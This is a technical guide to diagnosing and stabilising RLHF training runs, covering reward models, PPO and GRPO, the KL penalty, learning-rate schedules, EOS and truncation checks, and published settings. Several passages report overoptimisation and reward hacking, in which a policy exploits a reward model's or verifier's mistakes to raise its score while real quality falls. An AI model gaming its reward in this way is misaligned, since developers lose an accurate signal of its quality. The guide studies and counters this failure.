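# How to stabilise a misbehaving RLHF run: learning rate, KL penalty, response length, end-of-sequence and truncation rules, and preference data

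## How an RLHF run works and where it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits qualities such as tone or a well-made summary, which people can recognise but cannot define with a formula. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the usual method in 2022, and Lambert (2026) describes its three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example responses until it answers questions instead of merely continuing a text. In the second, developers collect preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with a label showing which one a person chose, and use them to train a reward model, a network that gives any response a single score. In the third, the language model (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) writes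 responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Runs go wrong in that final stage. The reward may plunge and stay down, or it may climb steadily while the responses get worse. Each remedy acts at a particular point in the training loop, so it helps to know the loop first.

### The reward model

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt an early OpenAI system that summarises Reddit posts, and their account is detailed enough to serve as a running example. Their reward model learns by minimising this loss, averaged over all preference pairs:

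loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response, y⁻ the rejected one, and r(x, y) the score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, so σ of the score gap is the reward model's estimate of how likely a person is to choose y⁺. Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If y⁺ scores 2 points higher than y⁻, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the gap, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Huang and colleagues shift the scores so that human-written summaries average zero.

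Faults in the preference data enter when the reward model is trained, before any reinforcement learning starts. If annotators marked the wrong response, or favoured long ones for reasons unrelated to quality, the reward model learns to score the same way, and every later step uses its scores without correcting them. Reward models are imprecise even without such faults. Huang and colleagues' largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, matched the human choice on about 69% of validation pairs, and their smallest on 63%. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) examined the pairs on which their Chinese-language reward model disagreed most with people. The model had given the higher score to the notably longer response, which often contained invented facts.

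### One training step

Each step begins with a batch of prompts, which are 512 Reddit posts in the summarisation example. For each prompt, the policy generates a response, called a rollout, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The rollout ends when the policy produces the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which marks the response as complete, or when the response reaches a length limit, here 53 tokens. The reward model then processes the prompt and response together, and the software uses the model's output at the EOS token as the score for the whole response.

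Next comes a charge for drifting. A reference model, which is a frozen copy of the policy as SFT left it, computes its own probability for every token in the rollout. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. In practice the software estimates it by summing, over the tokens, the logarithm of the policy's probability minus the logarithm of the reference model's. The reward that the algorithm tries to raise is

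R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where β (beta) sets the price of each unit of drift. With β at 0.05, the value in the summarisation runs, a response that scores 4.5 and has drifted by 20 units earns 4.5 − 1 = 3.5.

A single reward for a whole response gives little information about which tokens contributed to it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic algorithm for this stage, therefore trains a value model alongside the policy to predict, at each token, the reward still to come. The advantage, A, is how much better or worse a token turned out than predicted. Estimates of A are noisy if they use only observed rewards and biased if they use only the value model's predictions, so PPO blends the two.

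Finally the policy's parameters change, in the direction that raises

the average over tokens of min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

The symbol ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the rollout, so it starts at 1. The clip function limits this ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2. Suppose a token with a positive advantage started with a probability of 10%. The objective rises until the probability reaches 12%, then turns flat, and the token stops contributing to the gradient. If the advantage is negative, this happens when the probability falls to 8%. When a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, taking the minimum preserves its gradient so that the update can still correct the mistake.

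Huang and colleagues generate a batch, make four passes over it, then discard it. They repeat this about 2,000 times.

Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but clipping only restrains movement away from the policy that generated the current batch. That starting point changes with every batch, so many small permitted updates can add up to a large change, which only the KL penalty measures. Clipping removes the incentive to move past its limit, but one oversized update can still exceed it. If a system makes only one update per batch, clipping does nothing, because the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the old policy's is 1 when the update begins. One update per batch is the default in the widely used training library documented on Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* page.

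### GRPO: comparing responses instead of predicting rewards

PPO uses four large models (policy, reference, reward and value), and the value model is a frequent source of trouble. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team omit the value model because they found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to obtain a reliable one in general. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also does without one. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If two of four responses earn 1 and the others 0, the first two get a positive advantage and the others a negative one of equal size. If all four earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the policy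 learns nothing from that prompt.

When the rewards come from a reward model, dividing by the spread can let scoring noise steer the update, because four responses whose scores lie within a hundredth of a point of each other still produce full-sized advantages. GRPO also puts the KL term directly into the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Hugging Face sets β to zero by default, as is now common, so a GRPO run may have no KL penalty unless someone turns it on.

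### What the main settings control

Each update changes the parameters by the learning rate times the gradient, which is the estimated direction of improvement. The learning rate therefore controls how far the policy moves in response to one batch. Beta controls how far the policy can move over the whole run before the KL penalty outweighs the extra reward, and so which policy counts as best. The response limit determines which rollouts end without an EOS token, and it caps the number of tokens over which small errors can accumulate. It was 53 tokens in the summarisation runs and 32,768 in the Qwen team's mathematics runs.

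None of these settings fixes a bad reward model. A lower learning rate makes the policy learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes more slowly, and a higher β limits how far it goes in exploiting them.

### Collapse and overoptimisation

Every gradient is estimated from a limited batch, so it contains both signal and noise. An update that is too large or too noisy can make the policy write worse responses. The next batch then consists of those responses, and training on them can make the policy even worse. The run can eventually collapse, meaning that reward or quality falls sharply and does not recover on its own. Gradients should shrink as a model fits its training data, but they grew during the mathematics runs in *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which suggests that they had become mostly noise.

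Noise can also come from the software. Most systems generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and compute updates with another. The two give slightly different probabilities for the same token under the same parameters, a discrepancy known as training-inference mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares two runs of a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that differ only in whether this mismatch is present. With the ordinary software, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With matching software, it kept rising and reached 0.753. Poorly chosen settings and a badly specified reward can also make a run collapse, so a collapse alone does not identify its cause. A collapse may also not recur when the run is repeated. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in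 reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a run of the small Gemma 4 model dropped to zero reward with a spike in loss and gradient, but a rerun with the same random seeds did not.

In overoptimisation, the reward-model score rises and training looks stable, but the quality that people would judge falls because the policy has found responses that the reward model overrates. Two of the smallest summarisation models that Huang and colleagues trained ended up with KL divergences of around 50 and 85. At β = 0.05, this meant KL penalties of roughly 2.5 and 4.3 points, yet their reward after the penalty was still higher than in the other runs. A GPT model acting as judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had started running words together without spaces.

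In 2023, Zheng and colleagues also saw the training loss converge stably and the reward rise, but neither human nor GPT-4 evaluation found better behaviour. They called this "pattern collapse", although the reward curve does not collapse. The standard account comes from 2022, when Leo Gao and colleagues trained policies against a learned reward model and checked them with a stronger "gold" one. As *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recounts, the learned score kept rising while the gold score peaked and then fell.

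The problem also occurs with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a medical question-answering run in which the reward came from rubrics (lists of grading criteria). The score on a separate evaluation peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the training score kept rising to 72%. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the pattern consistent across training methods and model sizes.

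### Runs with verifiable rewards

Much of the recent evidence on stability comes from runs that have no reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term from *Tulu 3* (2024), an automatic check replaces the reward model. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one and returns 1 or 0. Part of the reason for this concentration of evidence is that researchers are working on RLVR, where Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, now places the main innovation. These runs are also easier to set up. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) points out that they remove the reward-model training stage and the subjectivity and cost of collecting preferences.

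When an RLHF run goes wrong, the cause could be the algorithm, the reward model or the people who labelled the preference pairs. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, removed most of that ambiguity. They had a small model attempt each problem in a mathematics collection 40 times and kept the 1,460 problems that it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Because the model could already solve each of these some of the time, a sound algorithm should bring it close to 100%. Plain GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then deteriorated.

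Both kinds of run share everything after the scoring step, including advantages, probability ratios, clipping and the learning rate. Both also limit response length and use separate programs to generate responses and train the model. Findings about collapse should therefore carry over to RLHF reasonably well, although the risk may depend on response length. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch between the two programs worsens as responses grow longer, so a chat model with short answers may be less prone to collapse than a mathematics model that writes thousands of tokens.

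Findings about overoptimisation carry over less well from runs with an automatic check to RLHF, and findings about preference data don't carry over at all. An automatic check is harder to fool than a reward model, but *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses how a policy can still earn more reward by producing wrong answers that the check accepts. Many of these runs also set the KL penalty coefficient, β, to zero, so they don't show how strong the penalty should be. *Tulu 3* kept the penalty and varied it. With a lower β, the policy drifted further and its average score across a range of benchmarks usually fell. When the team added reward-model scores to the automatic check, the results became noisier. RLHF runs always have that noise, so a learning rate that proved safe under an automatic check may be too high for them.

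## Reading the logs and choosing the first remedy

Reward and loss, the two numbers people look at first in the logs, are poor guides to an RLHF run. Both looked healthy during the 2023 "pattern collapse" described earlier, so Zheng and colleagues compared good and bad versions of their 7-billion-parameter chat model to see which measurements differed. The clearest differences were in KL divergence from the reference model, average response length, and perplexity, which measures how uncertain the policy is about its own next token. A perplexity of 1 means complete certainty, and 10 means as much uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The failed policy wrote longer responses overall, with lower perplexity, because it had settled into fixed patterns that earned high scores. The distribution of scores also developed a long tail, so a histogram of scores is more useful than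 the average alone.

These measurements are much more useful for detecting serious failures than for ranking two good policies. Length and perplexity also shifted early in training under every setting that Zheng and colleagues tried, including the stable ones, and they suspected that a bias in the reward model was the cause. An early shift is therefore a reason to read some responses, but it doesn't prove that the run has failed.

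### How early the warning comes

Later work, mostly on runs with verifiable rewards, shows that trouble is often visible well before the reward falls. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about runs on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) says the warning usually comes 30 to 100 steps ahead. The most predictive sign, according to Verma, is entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens and is zero when the policy is certain of the next token. In a typical collapse, entropy falls from about 0.4 per token to below 0.05. Verma suggests intervening once it has stayed under 0.10 for about ten steps.

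*Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) found a different early sign. In its experiments, the mismatch between training and inference often grew before entropy or the gradient did anything unusual. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) tested a rule that combined several signs, using language-model agents rewarded for accurate predictions. The rule raised an alarm only when entropy had declined, prediction scores had reached 0.95 and length was close to its maximum. Its designers set the thresholds on four collapsed runs and then applied them unchanged to others. The rule caught all three new collapses of the relevant kind, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. An ordinary RLHF run has no prediction score, so it can't use this exact rule, but it can use the same approach of combining several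 signs and fixing the thresholds in advance.

Entropy is less useful for judging how good a model will become. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training choices, and entropy fell in every experiment, including the successful ones. Two runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 responses had almost identical entropy curves, yet the larger batch gave much better results on outside benchmarks throughout training. A gradual decline is normal and keeping entropy high doesn't guarantee a better model, but a crash towards zero is still a good reason to stop a run.

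None of these signs reliably detects overoptimisation, so an RLHF run also needs an independent judge to compare responses on held-out prompts. The judge can be people or a language model not used in training. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page reports such a test for a 1-billion-parameter summarisation model. GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the SFT model's.

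### Signs, likely causes and first remedies

TRL, Hugging Face's training library, has separate PPO and GRPO trainers that log different metrics, some with easily confused names. In the PPO trainer, `objective/kl` measures drift from the reference model, while `policy/approxkl_avg` measures the change between consecutive policies. In the GRPO trainer, `completions/clipped_ratio` is the truncation rate, while the clipping of probability ratios is logged under `clip_ratio`. Hugging Face notes that GRPO logs KL only if β is above zero, so a default run doesn't record drift from the reference model. Setting a very small β enables KL logging but requires running the reference model.

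The PPO trainer logs two entropy metrics. `policy/entropy_avg` is an average per token, so a threshold such as Verma's 0.10 applies to it. `objective/entropy` is a total over the whole response, so it can rise just because responses get longer. The PPO page lists neither length nor perplexity among its metrics, although these were two of the three most informative measurements in 2023. Anyone using that trainer should log response length separately. Dividing `objective/entropy` by the average length and taking the exponential then gives a rough perplexity.

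Average length itself combines two quantities:

mean length = (1 − t) × mean length of finished responses + t × length limit

where t is the truncation rate. With a limit of 1,000 tokens and finished responses averaging 300, raising t from 5% to 30% lifts the mean from 335 to 510, even though no finished response has become longer.

The probability ratio should stay close to 1. Hugging Face treats averages such as 2.0, 1,000 or 0.1 as a sign that updates are too drastic. An average near 1 doesn't prove that the run is healthy, because tokens that become more likely can offset tokens that become less likely. The variance, `val/ratio_var`, shows whether that is happening.

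In *Lecture 4* of his RLHF course, Lambert gives illustrative ranges for the other metrics. He considers a clip fraction of 5–30% healthy and one above 50% unhealthy. Zero is also a bad sign, except in a run that makes only one update per batch. He expects KL to rise gradually to between 2 and 5 and treats anything above 10 as an explosion. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* also recommends staying between 0 and 10, while Verma sets the limit at about 0.5. These KL figures are comparable only if the units match, since some software reports KL per token and some sums it over the whole response. A KL of 0.1 per token adds up to 30 over a 300-token response.

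| Sign | TRL metric | Likely causes | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio far from 1, or its variance jumps | `val/ratio`, `val/ratio_var` | Updates too large; out-of-date rollouts; software mismatch | Lower the learning rate, unless the ratio is already wrong before the first update on a batch; then check the software |
| High clip fraction | `policy/clipfrac_avg`, `clip_ratio/region_mean` | Updates too large; too many passes over each batch | Lower the learning rate, then reduce the passes |
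| Spikes in gradient norm (the size of the gradient) | In neither trainer's list of metrics | Noisy batch; extreme rewards; numerical errors | Check for extreme rewards, then lower the learning rate |
| KL to the reference model climbs | `objective/kl`, `kl` | Sudden jump: updates too large. Steady climb: weak KL penalty | Lower the learning rate for a jump; raise β for a steady climb |
| Entropy crashes towards zero | `policy/entropy_avg`, `entropy` | Policy repeating a few patterns | Read samples, then lower the learning rate |
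| Mean length rises | `completions/mean_length` | Longer finished responses, more truncation, or both | Separate the two before choosing a remedy |
| Finished responses get longer | `completions/mean_terminated_length` | Reward model favours length | Compare scores with lengths, then discourage padding |
| Truncation rate rises | `completions/clipped_ratio` | Missing EOS tokens; longer answers; limit too low | Check how responses end before changing the limit |
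| Fewer EOS tokens for the same number of rollouts | `val/num_eos_tokens` | Faulty stopping rule or masking; policy no longer ending its answers | Check EOS handling |
| Reward-model score rises but the judge's verdict doesn't | `objective/scores`, plus a separate evaluation | Overoptimisation; faults in the preference data | Return to the checkpoint that the judge rated best and raise β; if the gap returns, audit the data |

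Several signs have more than one possible cause, so the remedies are starting points. PPO also has a value model to check. Hugging Face warns that the value model's loss, `loss/value_avg`, spikes when training goes badly. walkinglabs' *Appendix A*, the debugging guide of a reinforcement learning course, suggests testing the value model by freezing the policy and training the value model on one fixed batch. If it can't learn to predict the rewards in that batch, the advantages computed from its predictions will push the policy in the wrong direction at any learning rate.

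Some faults leave the training curves looking normal. Lambert's examples include counting prompt tokens in the loss and attaching the reward to padding instead of the last generated token. An immediate crash often means that a setting has the wrong value. For example, group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a variant of GRPO that uses one probability ratio for the whole response, needs much tighter clipping than GRPO. Verma found that reusing GRPO's clipping value of 0.2 made the loss undefined on the first step.

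### Testing one change at a time

It is tempting to lower the learning rate, raise β and shorten the responses all at once. If the run recovers, nobody knows which change helped, and the other two may be holding it back. A slower procedure gives a usable answer:

1. Stop the run and save its settings, code version, random seed and logs.
2. Read sampled responses. walkinglabs recommends looking at high-scoring, low-scoring and random ones. Repetition, padding and missing endings are obvious on the page, and TRL's PPO trainer already logs sample responses with their scores.
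3. Return to the last good checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the policy. Since the damage may begin 30 to 100 steps before the reward falls, the checkpoint with the highest reward may already be too late. Choose one at which the judge's verdict and the other signs were normal. Keep the original reference model, because replacing it with the checkpoint would reset the measured drift to zero.
4. Write down what would count as a cure: which numbers must recover, by how much and for how many steps.
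5. Change one thing. If the budget allows, also restart an unchanged copy from the same checkpoint.
6. Compare the results on a fixed set of prompts held out from training, with the same sampling temperature, length limit and prompt template throughout.

The unchanged copy matters because some failures, like the Gemma collapse described earlier, don't recur. If the developers had lowered the learning rate before their rerun, they would probably have credited the lower rate. Stable runs also vary. Khatri and colleagues repeated their full recipe three times and found its estimated final pass rate varied by up to 0.015, so they treated differences within 0.02 as noise. To test the parts of the recipe, they reverted one choice at a time and kept the rest fixed. Each of these runs used 16,000 GPU-hours.

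The set of prompts must also be large enough. If a judge prefers the new model on about half of n prompts, the standard error of that share is roughly √(0.25/n), which is 8 percentage points with 36 prompts and 2 points with 500. When Verma expanded an evaluation from 36 samples to 500, the ranking changed.

Restarting can rescue a run without any other change, but it doesn't always work. In Khatri and colleagues' mathematics experiments, several GSPO runs diverged partway through, with a sudden drop in performance. The 8-billion-parameter models recovered after a restart from a stable checkpoint. The much larger Scout, a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its parameters for each token), became unstable again after repeated restarts. The team looked for a bug and found none. If a run fails again from a healthy checkpoint, bad luck is a less likely explanation, and further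 restarts without a change probably waste computing time.

### Which remedy to try first

When the logs clearly indicate one cause, it makes sense to address that cause first. They are often ambiguous, because large updates can raise the clip fraction, KL and response length together. In that case, a reasonable default is to adjust the learning rate first, then the KL penalty, response length, end-of-sequence and truncation rules, and finally the preference data. Each step tends to take more work than the one before and to be harder to reverse.

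The learning rate is a single number, and lowering it doesn't change the reward for any response, so reward curves from before and after remain comparable. The main drawback is slower training. The KL coefficient β is also a single number, but changing it changes which policy counts as best, and raising it from zero in a GRPO run means running a reference model as well. Measures against long responses change what the policy learns to write and can remove useful detail. New EOS or truncation rules require changes to the code that stops, scores or masks responses, and the same response may then receive a different reward. Correcting preference data takes even longer because people must reread pairs, developers must retrain the reward model, and the policy must start again with scores on a new scale. Changes to the architecture come last because they invalidate even more of the earlier work.

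A lower learning rate can seem to fix overoptimisation when it has only delayed it. Comparing the judge's verdicts at equal KL, as well as after equal numbers of steps, helps to reveal this. Lambert would also rank larger batches among the top remedies. They reduce gradient variance in proportion to batch size, and he considers them more effective than most hyperparameter tuning, but each update needs more rollouts.

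A serious objection to this order is that checking whether responses end properly takes minutes, and no learning rate or KL penalty can repair a broken stopping rule. If the software fails to recognise the model's end-of-sequence token, every experiment with other settings is wasted. walkinglabs more broadly recommends checking the data, the evaluation and the reward before changing the algorithm. Its list of common mistakes includes swapped labels for chosen and rejected responses.

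The objection holds for inspections. Before any rerun, it makes sense to count EOS tokens, read some truncated responses and look through a few dozen preference pairs. Any bug found this way should be fixed first, wherever it falls in the order. The case for starting with the learning rate applies once these quick checks have found nothing and each further attempt requires a training run.

### Two invented examples

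The numbers below are invented. Both runs train a chat model against a reward model, with 512 rollouts per batch, several updates on each batch and a limit of 1,000 tokens per response. They look the same at step 200, and by step 240 reward has fallen in both. KL is summed over each response, and the judge compares the policy with the SFT model on 500 fixed prompts.

| Measurement | Both runs, step 200 | Run A, step 240 | Run B, step 240 |
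|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Judge prefers the policy | 58% | 44% | 49% |
| Variance of probability ratio | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Clip fraction | 12% | 47% | 13% |
| Gradient norm | 0.8 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| KL to reference model | 3.0 | 13.0 | 3.4 |
| Entropy per token | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Mean length | 321 | 333 | 503 |
| Length of finished responses | 285 | 290 | 280 |
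| Truncation rate | 5% | 6% | 31% |
| EOS tokens per batch | 486 | 481 | 353 |

Run A needs a lower learning rate. The speed of the KL's rise matters more here than its level of 13, which might suggest raising β. KL took 200 steps to reach 3, then rose by 10 in only 40 steps, about 17 times as fast. The clip fraction, the variance of the ratio and the gradient norm jumped as well, so individual updates have become too large. Responses still end normally. The next test is to restart from step 200 with half the learning rate, alongside an unchanged copy. The run might count as cured if, for the next 100 steps, the clip fraction stays below 30% and KL below 6, while the judge's preference returns to at least 56%. If the unchanged copy does equally well, the recovery can't be credited to the lower learning rate.

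Run B needs an EOS check. Its mean length has risen by more than half, and the entire increase comes from responses that never finish. Finished responses are slightly shorter than before, so padding doesn't explain the rise. The small rise in KL doesn't rule out an EOS problem, because ending a response involves only one token among hundreds. Suppose that, at the point where an answer should stop, the reference model gives the EOS token a probability of 90% and the policy now gives it 60%. If all other probabilities keep their relative sizes, that change adds only about 0.3 to the KL of the whole response.

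Reading the truncated responses should narrow down the cause. Complete answers followed by filler would suggest a problem with the stopping rule or a policy that no longer produces the EOS token. Useful answers that break off mid-sentence would suggest that the limit is too low for these prompts. If the software turns out to be discarding the EOS token, the criterion to record for a successful fix is a truncation rate back near 5% and a judge's preference of at least 56%, with the learning rate and β unchanged.

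## Lowering the learning rate

Run A, an invented example, needed a lower learning rate because its updates had become too large. The progress from an update grows in proportion to its size, but the damage from noise grows with the square of its size. Halving the rate therefore halves the progress per update but cuts the damage from noise to a quarter.

### Why a smaller step helps

Zhang and colleagues derive this from a standard assumption in optimisation. Let J be the policy's expected reward, g the true gradient of J, and Δ the change that one update makes to the parameters. Assume that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, where L is a constant called the smoothness. Then

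J(after) ≥ J(before) + g·Δ − (L/2)‖Δ‖²

The middle term is the improvement expected from the current slope. The last term is the most that curvature can reduce that improvement, for example when a step is large enough to pass a peak and go down the other side.

A real update is Δ = η(g + ξ), where η is the learning rate and ξ is noise with an average of zero and a variance of V. Averaged over many possible batches, the noise cancels out of the middle term, which becomes η‖g‖². It doesn't cancel out of the last term, because a squared length is never negative. This leaves

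expected gain ≥ η‖g‖² − (L/2)·η²·(‖g‖² + V)

If L and ‖g‖² both equal 1, the guaranteed gain is η − 5.5η² with a noise variance of 10 and η − 20.5η² with a variance of 40.

| Noise variance | Learning rate | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | −0.020 |
| 10 | 0.1 | +0.045 |
| 40 | 0.1 | −0.105 |
| 40 | 0.02 | +0.012 |

A rate of 0.1 is safe at the lower noise level but not at the higher one, so a run can fail after hundreds of good steps with no change in its settings. As the policy improves, the true gradient shrinks while the noise stays the same or grows, and the same rate becomes too high.

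A negative number here means the update is no longer guaranteed to raise the reward and may lower it. The learning rates in the example are also far larger than those used in practice. Most RLHF runs use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient before applying the learning rate, so the formula explains the direction of the effect but can't be used to choose a learning rate.

The full bound includes bias, which is error that points the same way in every batch. A bias b adds a term of roughly η(g·b), which shrinks only in proportion to the learning rate, just as progress does. If J is quality as people would judge it, a reward model's systematic mistakes are a bias of this kind. When they point against the true gradient and outweigh it, every step makes the policy worse, however small the step, so a lower learning rate only slows overoptimisation.

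Large steps can do harm even without noise. In *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, Suk and Duan (2025) constructed a problem in which every update points in the right direction, yet too high a learning rate lowers the success rate at every step until it reaches zero. With a small enough learning rate, the policy approaches perfect success under the same conditions. This happens because a model usually has many ways to get a problem wrong and only a few to get it right, so a large step that favours correct responses on average can still boost a few wrong ones sharply enough to outweigh the gain.

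In Suk and Duan's analysis, the largest safe step shrinks as responses get longer and as the success rate approaches 100%. GRPO's steps also shrink near 100%, but not fast enough. By their formulas, GRPO's step is three times as large relative to the safe limit at 90% success as at 50%, and about ten times as large at 99%. They suggest this may be why some runs stall short of perfect scores. Their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model support the predicted shape of the learning curve, but they didn't test how high the rate could go before the model collapsed. The theory also assumes rewards of 0 or 1, so for RLHF it gives a general reason to lower the rate late in training, but no formula for doing so.

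### The best-documented case

Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed test of this remedy. They trained two Qwen3 base models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 13,000 mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. Each step made one update using 64 problems with 16 responses each. Responses could be up to 8,192 tokens long, and there was no KL penalty. At a constant learning rate of 1e-6, the 4-billion-parameter model's validation accuracy collapsed near step 300, around the time the training-inference mismatch rose sharply.

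At 1e-7, the mismatch stayed under control. The model improved slowly for a long time and then surged at around step 1,500, whereas a run that was only slower would have followed the old curve stretched tenfold. Rounding errors unrelated to the model's parameters would have been equally large at either rate, so Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that large, noisy updates push the parameters into regions where small numerical differences have bigger effects.

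A constant learning rate of 1e-7 wastes time in the early phase, when the higher rate is still safe. It is better to start at 1e-6 and cut the rate later, but that requires knowing when to cut it. The number of passes through the dataset was a poor guide. Training collapsed later with a quarter of the problems than with all of them, and with 2.5% of the problems the model still improved for 300 steps.

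Response length was a more useful signal. In both models, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps, roughly 100 steps into training and long before the collapse. Longer responses also amplify the mismatch. The resulting schedule keeps the initial rate until about 1.8 times the step at which length surged, then halves it, and halves it again each time the same number of steps passes, down to a floor of one tenth of the initial rate. If length surges at step 110, the first three halvings come at about steps 200, 400 and 600.

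| Model | Step of length surge | First halving | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 110 | 125 | 1.1 | Stable |
| 4 billion | 110 | 204 | 1.9 | Stable, slightly better accuracy |
| 4 billion | 110 | 250 | 2.3 | Stable for longer, then collapsed |
| 8 billion | 90 | 100 | 1.1 | Little lost by cutting early |
| 8 billion | 90 | 160 | 1.8 | Best result |
| 8 billion | 90 | 204 | 2.3 | Accuracy on competition problems declined |

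Both failures came when the first learning rate cut was made 2.3 times as far into training as the surge. Cutting early did little harm, so the exact factor of 1.8 probably matters less than making the cut before the run is twice as far along as it was when the surge appeared.

The schedule also helped where two popular software-level remedies fell short. Importance sampling reweights the data to correct for the mismatch. Of the variants tested, only one, which caps each token's weight, prevented the collapse. Most of the others delayed it but then failed more completely than the uncorrected run. Adding the schedule stabilised one of the failed variants, which discards tokens with extreme weights. Adding it to the successful variant raised validation accuracy further and reduced the spikes in mismatch. Switching from the BF16 number format to the more precise FP16, as Qi and colleagues proposed,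 didn't prevent the collapse here, but the schedule did, with the same halving interval as before.

These are strong results for a simple change, but they come from two small models of one family and one dataset, and Zhang and colleagues chose the factor of 1.8 from the same runs it describes. Lowering the rate also isn't the only fix for this kind of collapse, since matching the software was enough in the zero-mismatch comparison described earlier. The length trigger is the least likely part to carry over to RLHF, because a chat model with short answers may never triple its response length, and a slower rise may only mean that the reward model scores long answers higher. Other warning signs, such as a jump in the gradient norm or the clip fraction, are safer triggers for RLHF.

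### Evidence from other runs

The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) shows the same trade-off between rates of 1e-5 and 1e-6 for a model that reasons about images. The higher rate raised reward faster at first but could later lead to falling reward and entropy collapse. When the team kept 1e-5 for a second stage with harder problems, entropy rose sharply instead, and the model began to lose what it had learned. A sudden change in entropy in either direction can therefore mean the rate is too high. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found a similar pattern for PPO on reasoning tasks, where a higher rate reached good accuracy sooner but with larger fluctuations and a faster loss of entropy.

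There is less direct evidence from preference-based training, and it is more mixed. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) compares the first 500 updates at learning rates of 5e-6 and 8e-6. Entropy was more volatile at the higher rate. KL grew rapidly in a variant that divides the reward among individual tokens, but stayed under tighter control in ordinary RLHF. A learning rate that works for one algorithm may therefore be too high for another, partly because they assign credit differently.

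*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) provides the best evidence that RLHF doesn't require very low learning rates. It tested PPO at a range of rates on Reddit summaries and a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The TRL library's default of 1.4e-5 did well in every case, although it is 28 times the 5e-7 used in some published recipes. But the paper compared rates by reward on validation prompts. That reward can keep rising during overoptimisation, so the results don't show which rate produced the answers people would like best.

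### Published learning rates

Published learning rates help in spotting a setting that is far out of range, but they help less in choosing between 1e-6 and 2e-6, because few teams explain how they chose theirs.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues used a learning rate of 5e-7 for the policy of their 7-billion-parameter chat model and 1.65e-6 for the value model. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which describes a training framework, used the same 5e-7 for the policy and 9e-6 for the value model to stabilise PPO. Reward rose steadily while KL stayed stable, and GPT-4 preferred the result to the SFT model on about 64% of 160 prompts, so a policy can evidently still learn at a rate that low.

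Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of 3e-6 for SFT, the reward model and PPO. They wanted a recipe that others could reproduce without a search, whereas OpenAI's original team had tuned each stage separately. The rate is therefore workable, but it wasn't chosen by comparing alternatives. The smallest models' overoptimised runs, described earlier, used the same rate.

| Source | Type of run | Policy rate | Value-model rate | Responses per batch | Updates per batch |
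|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 2023 | RLHF, chat | 5e-7 | 1.65e-6 | 128 | At least 4 |
| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | RLHF, summaries | 3e-6 | 3e-6 | 512 | 4 |
| Hu and colleagues, 2024 | RLHF, chat | 5e-7 | 9e-6 | 1,024 | 8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Verifiable rewards | 1e-6, then halved | None | 1,024 | 1 |

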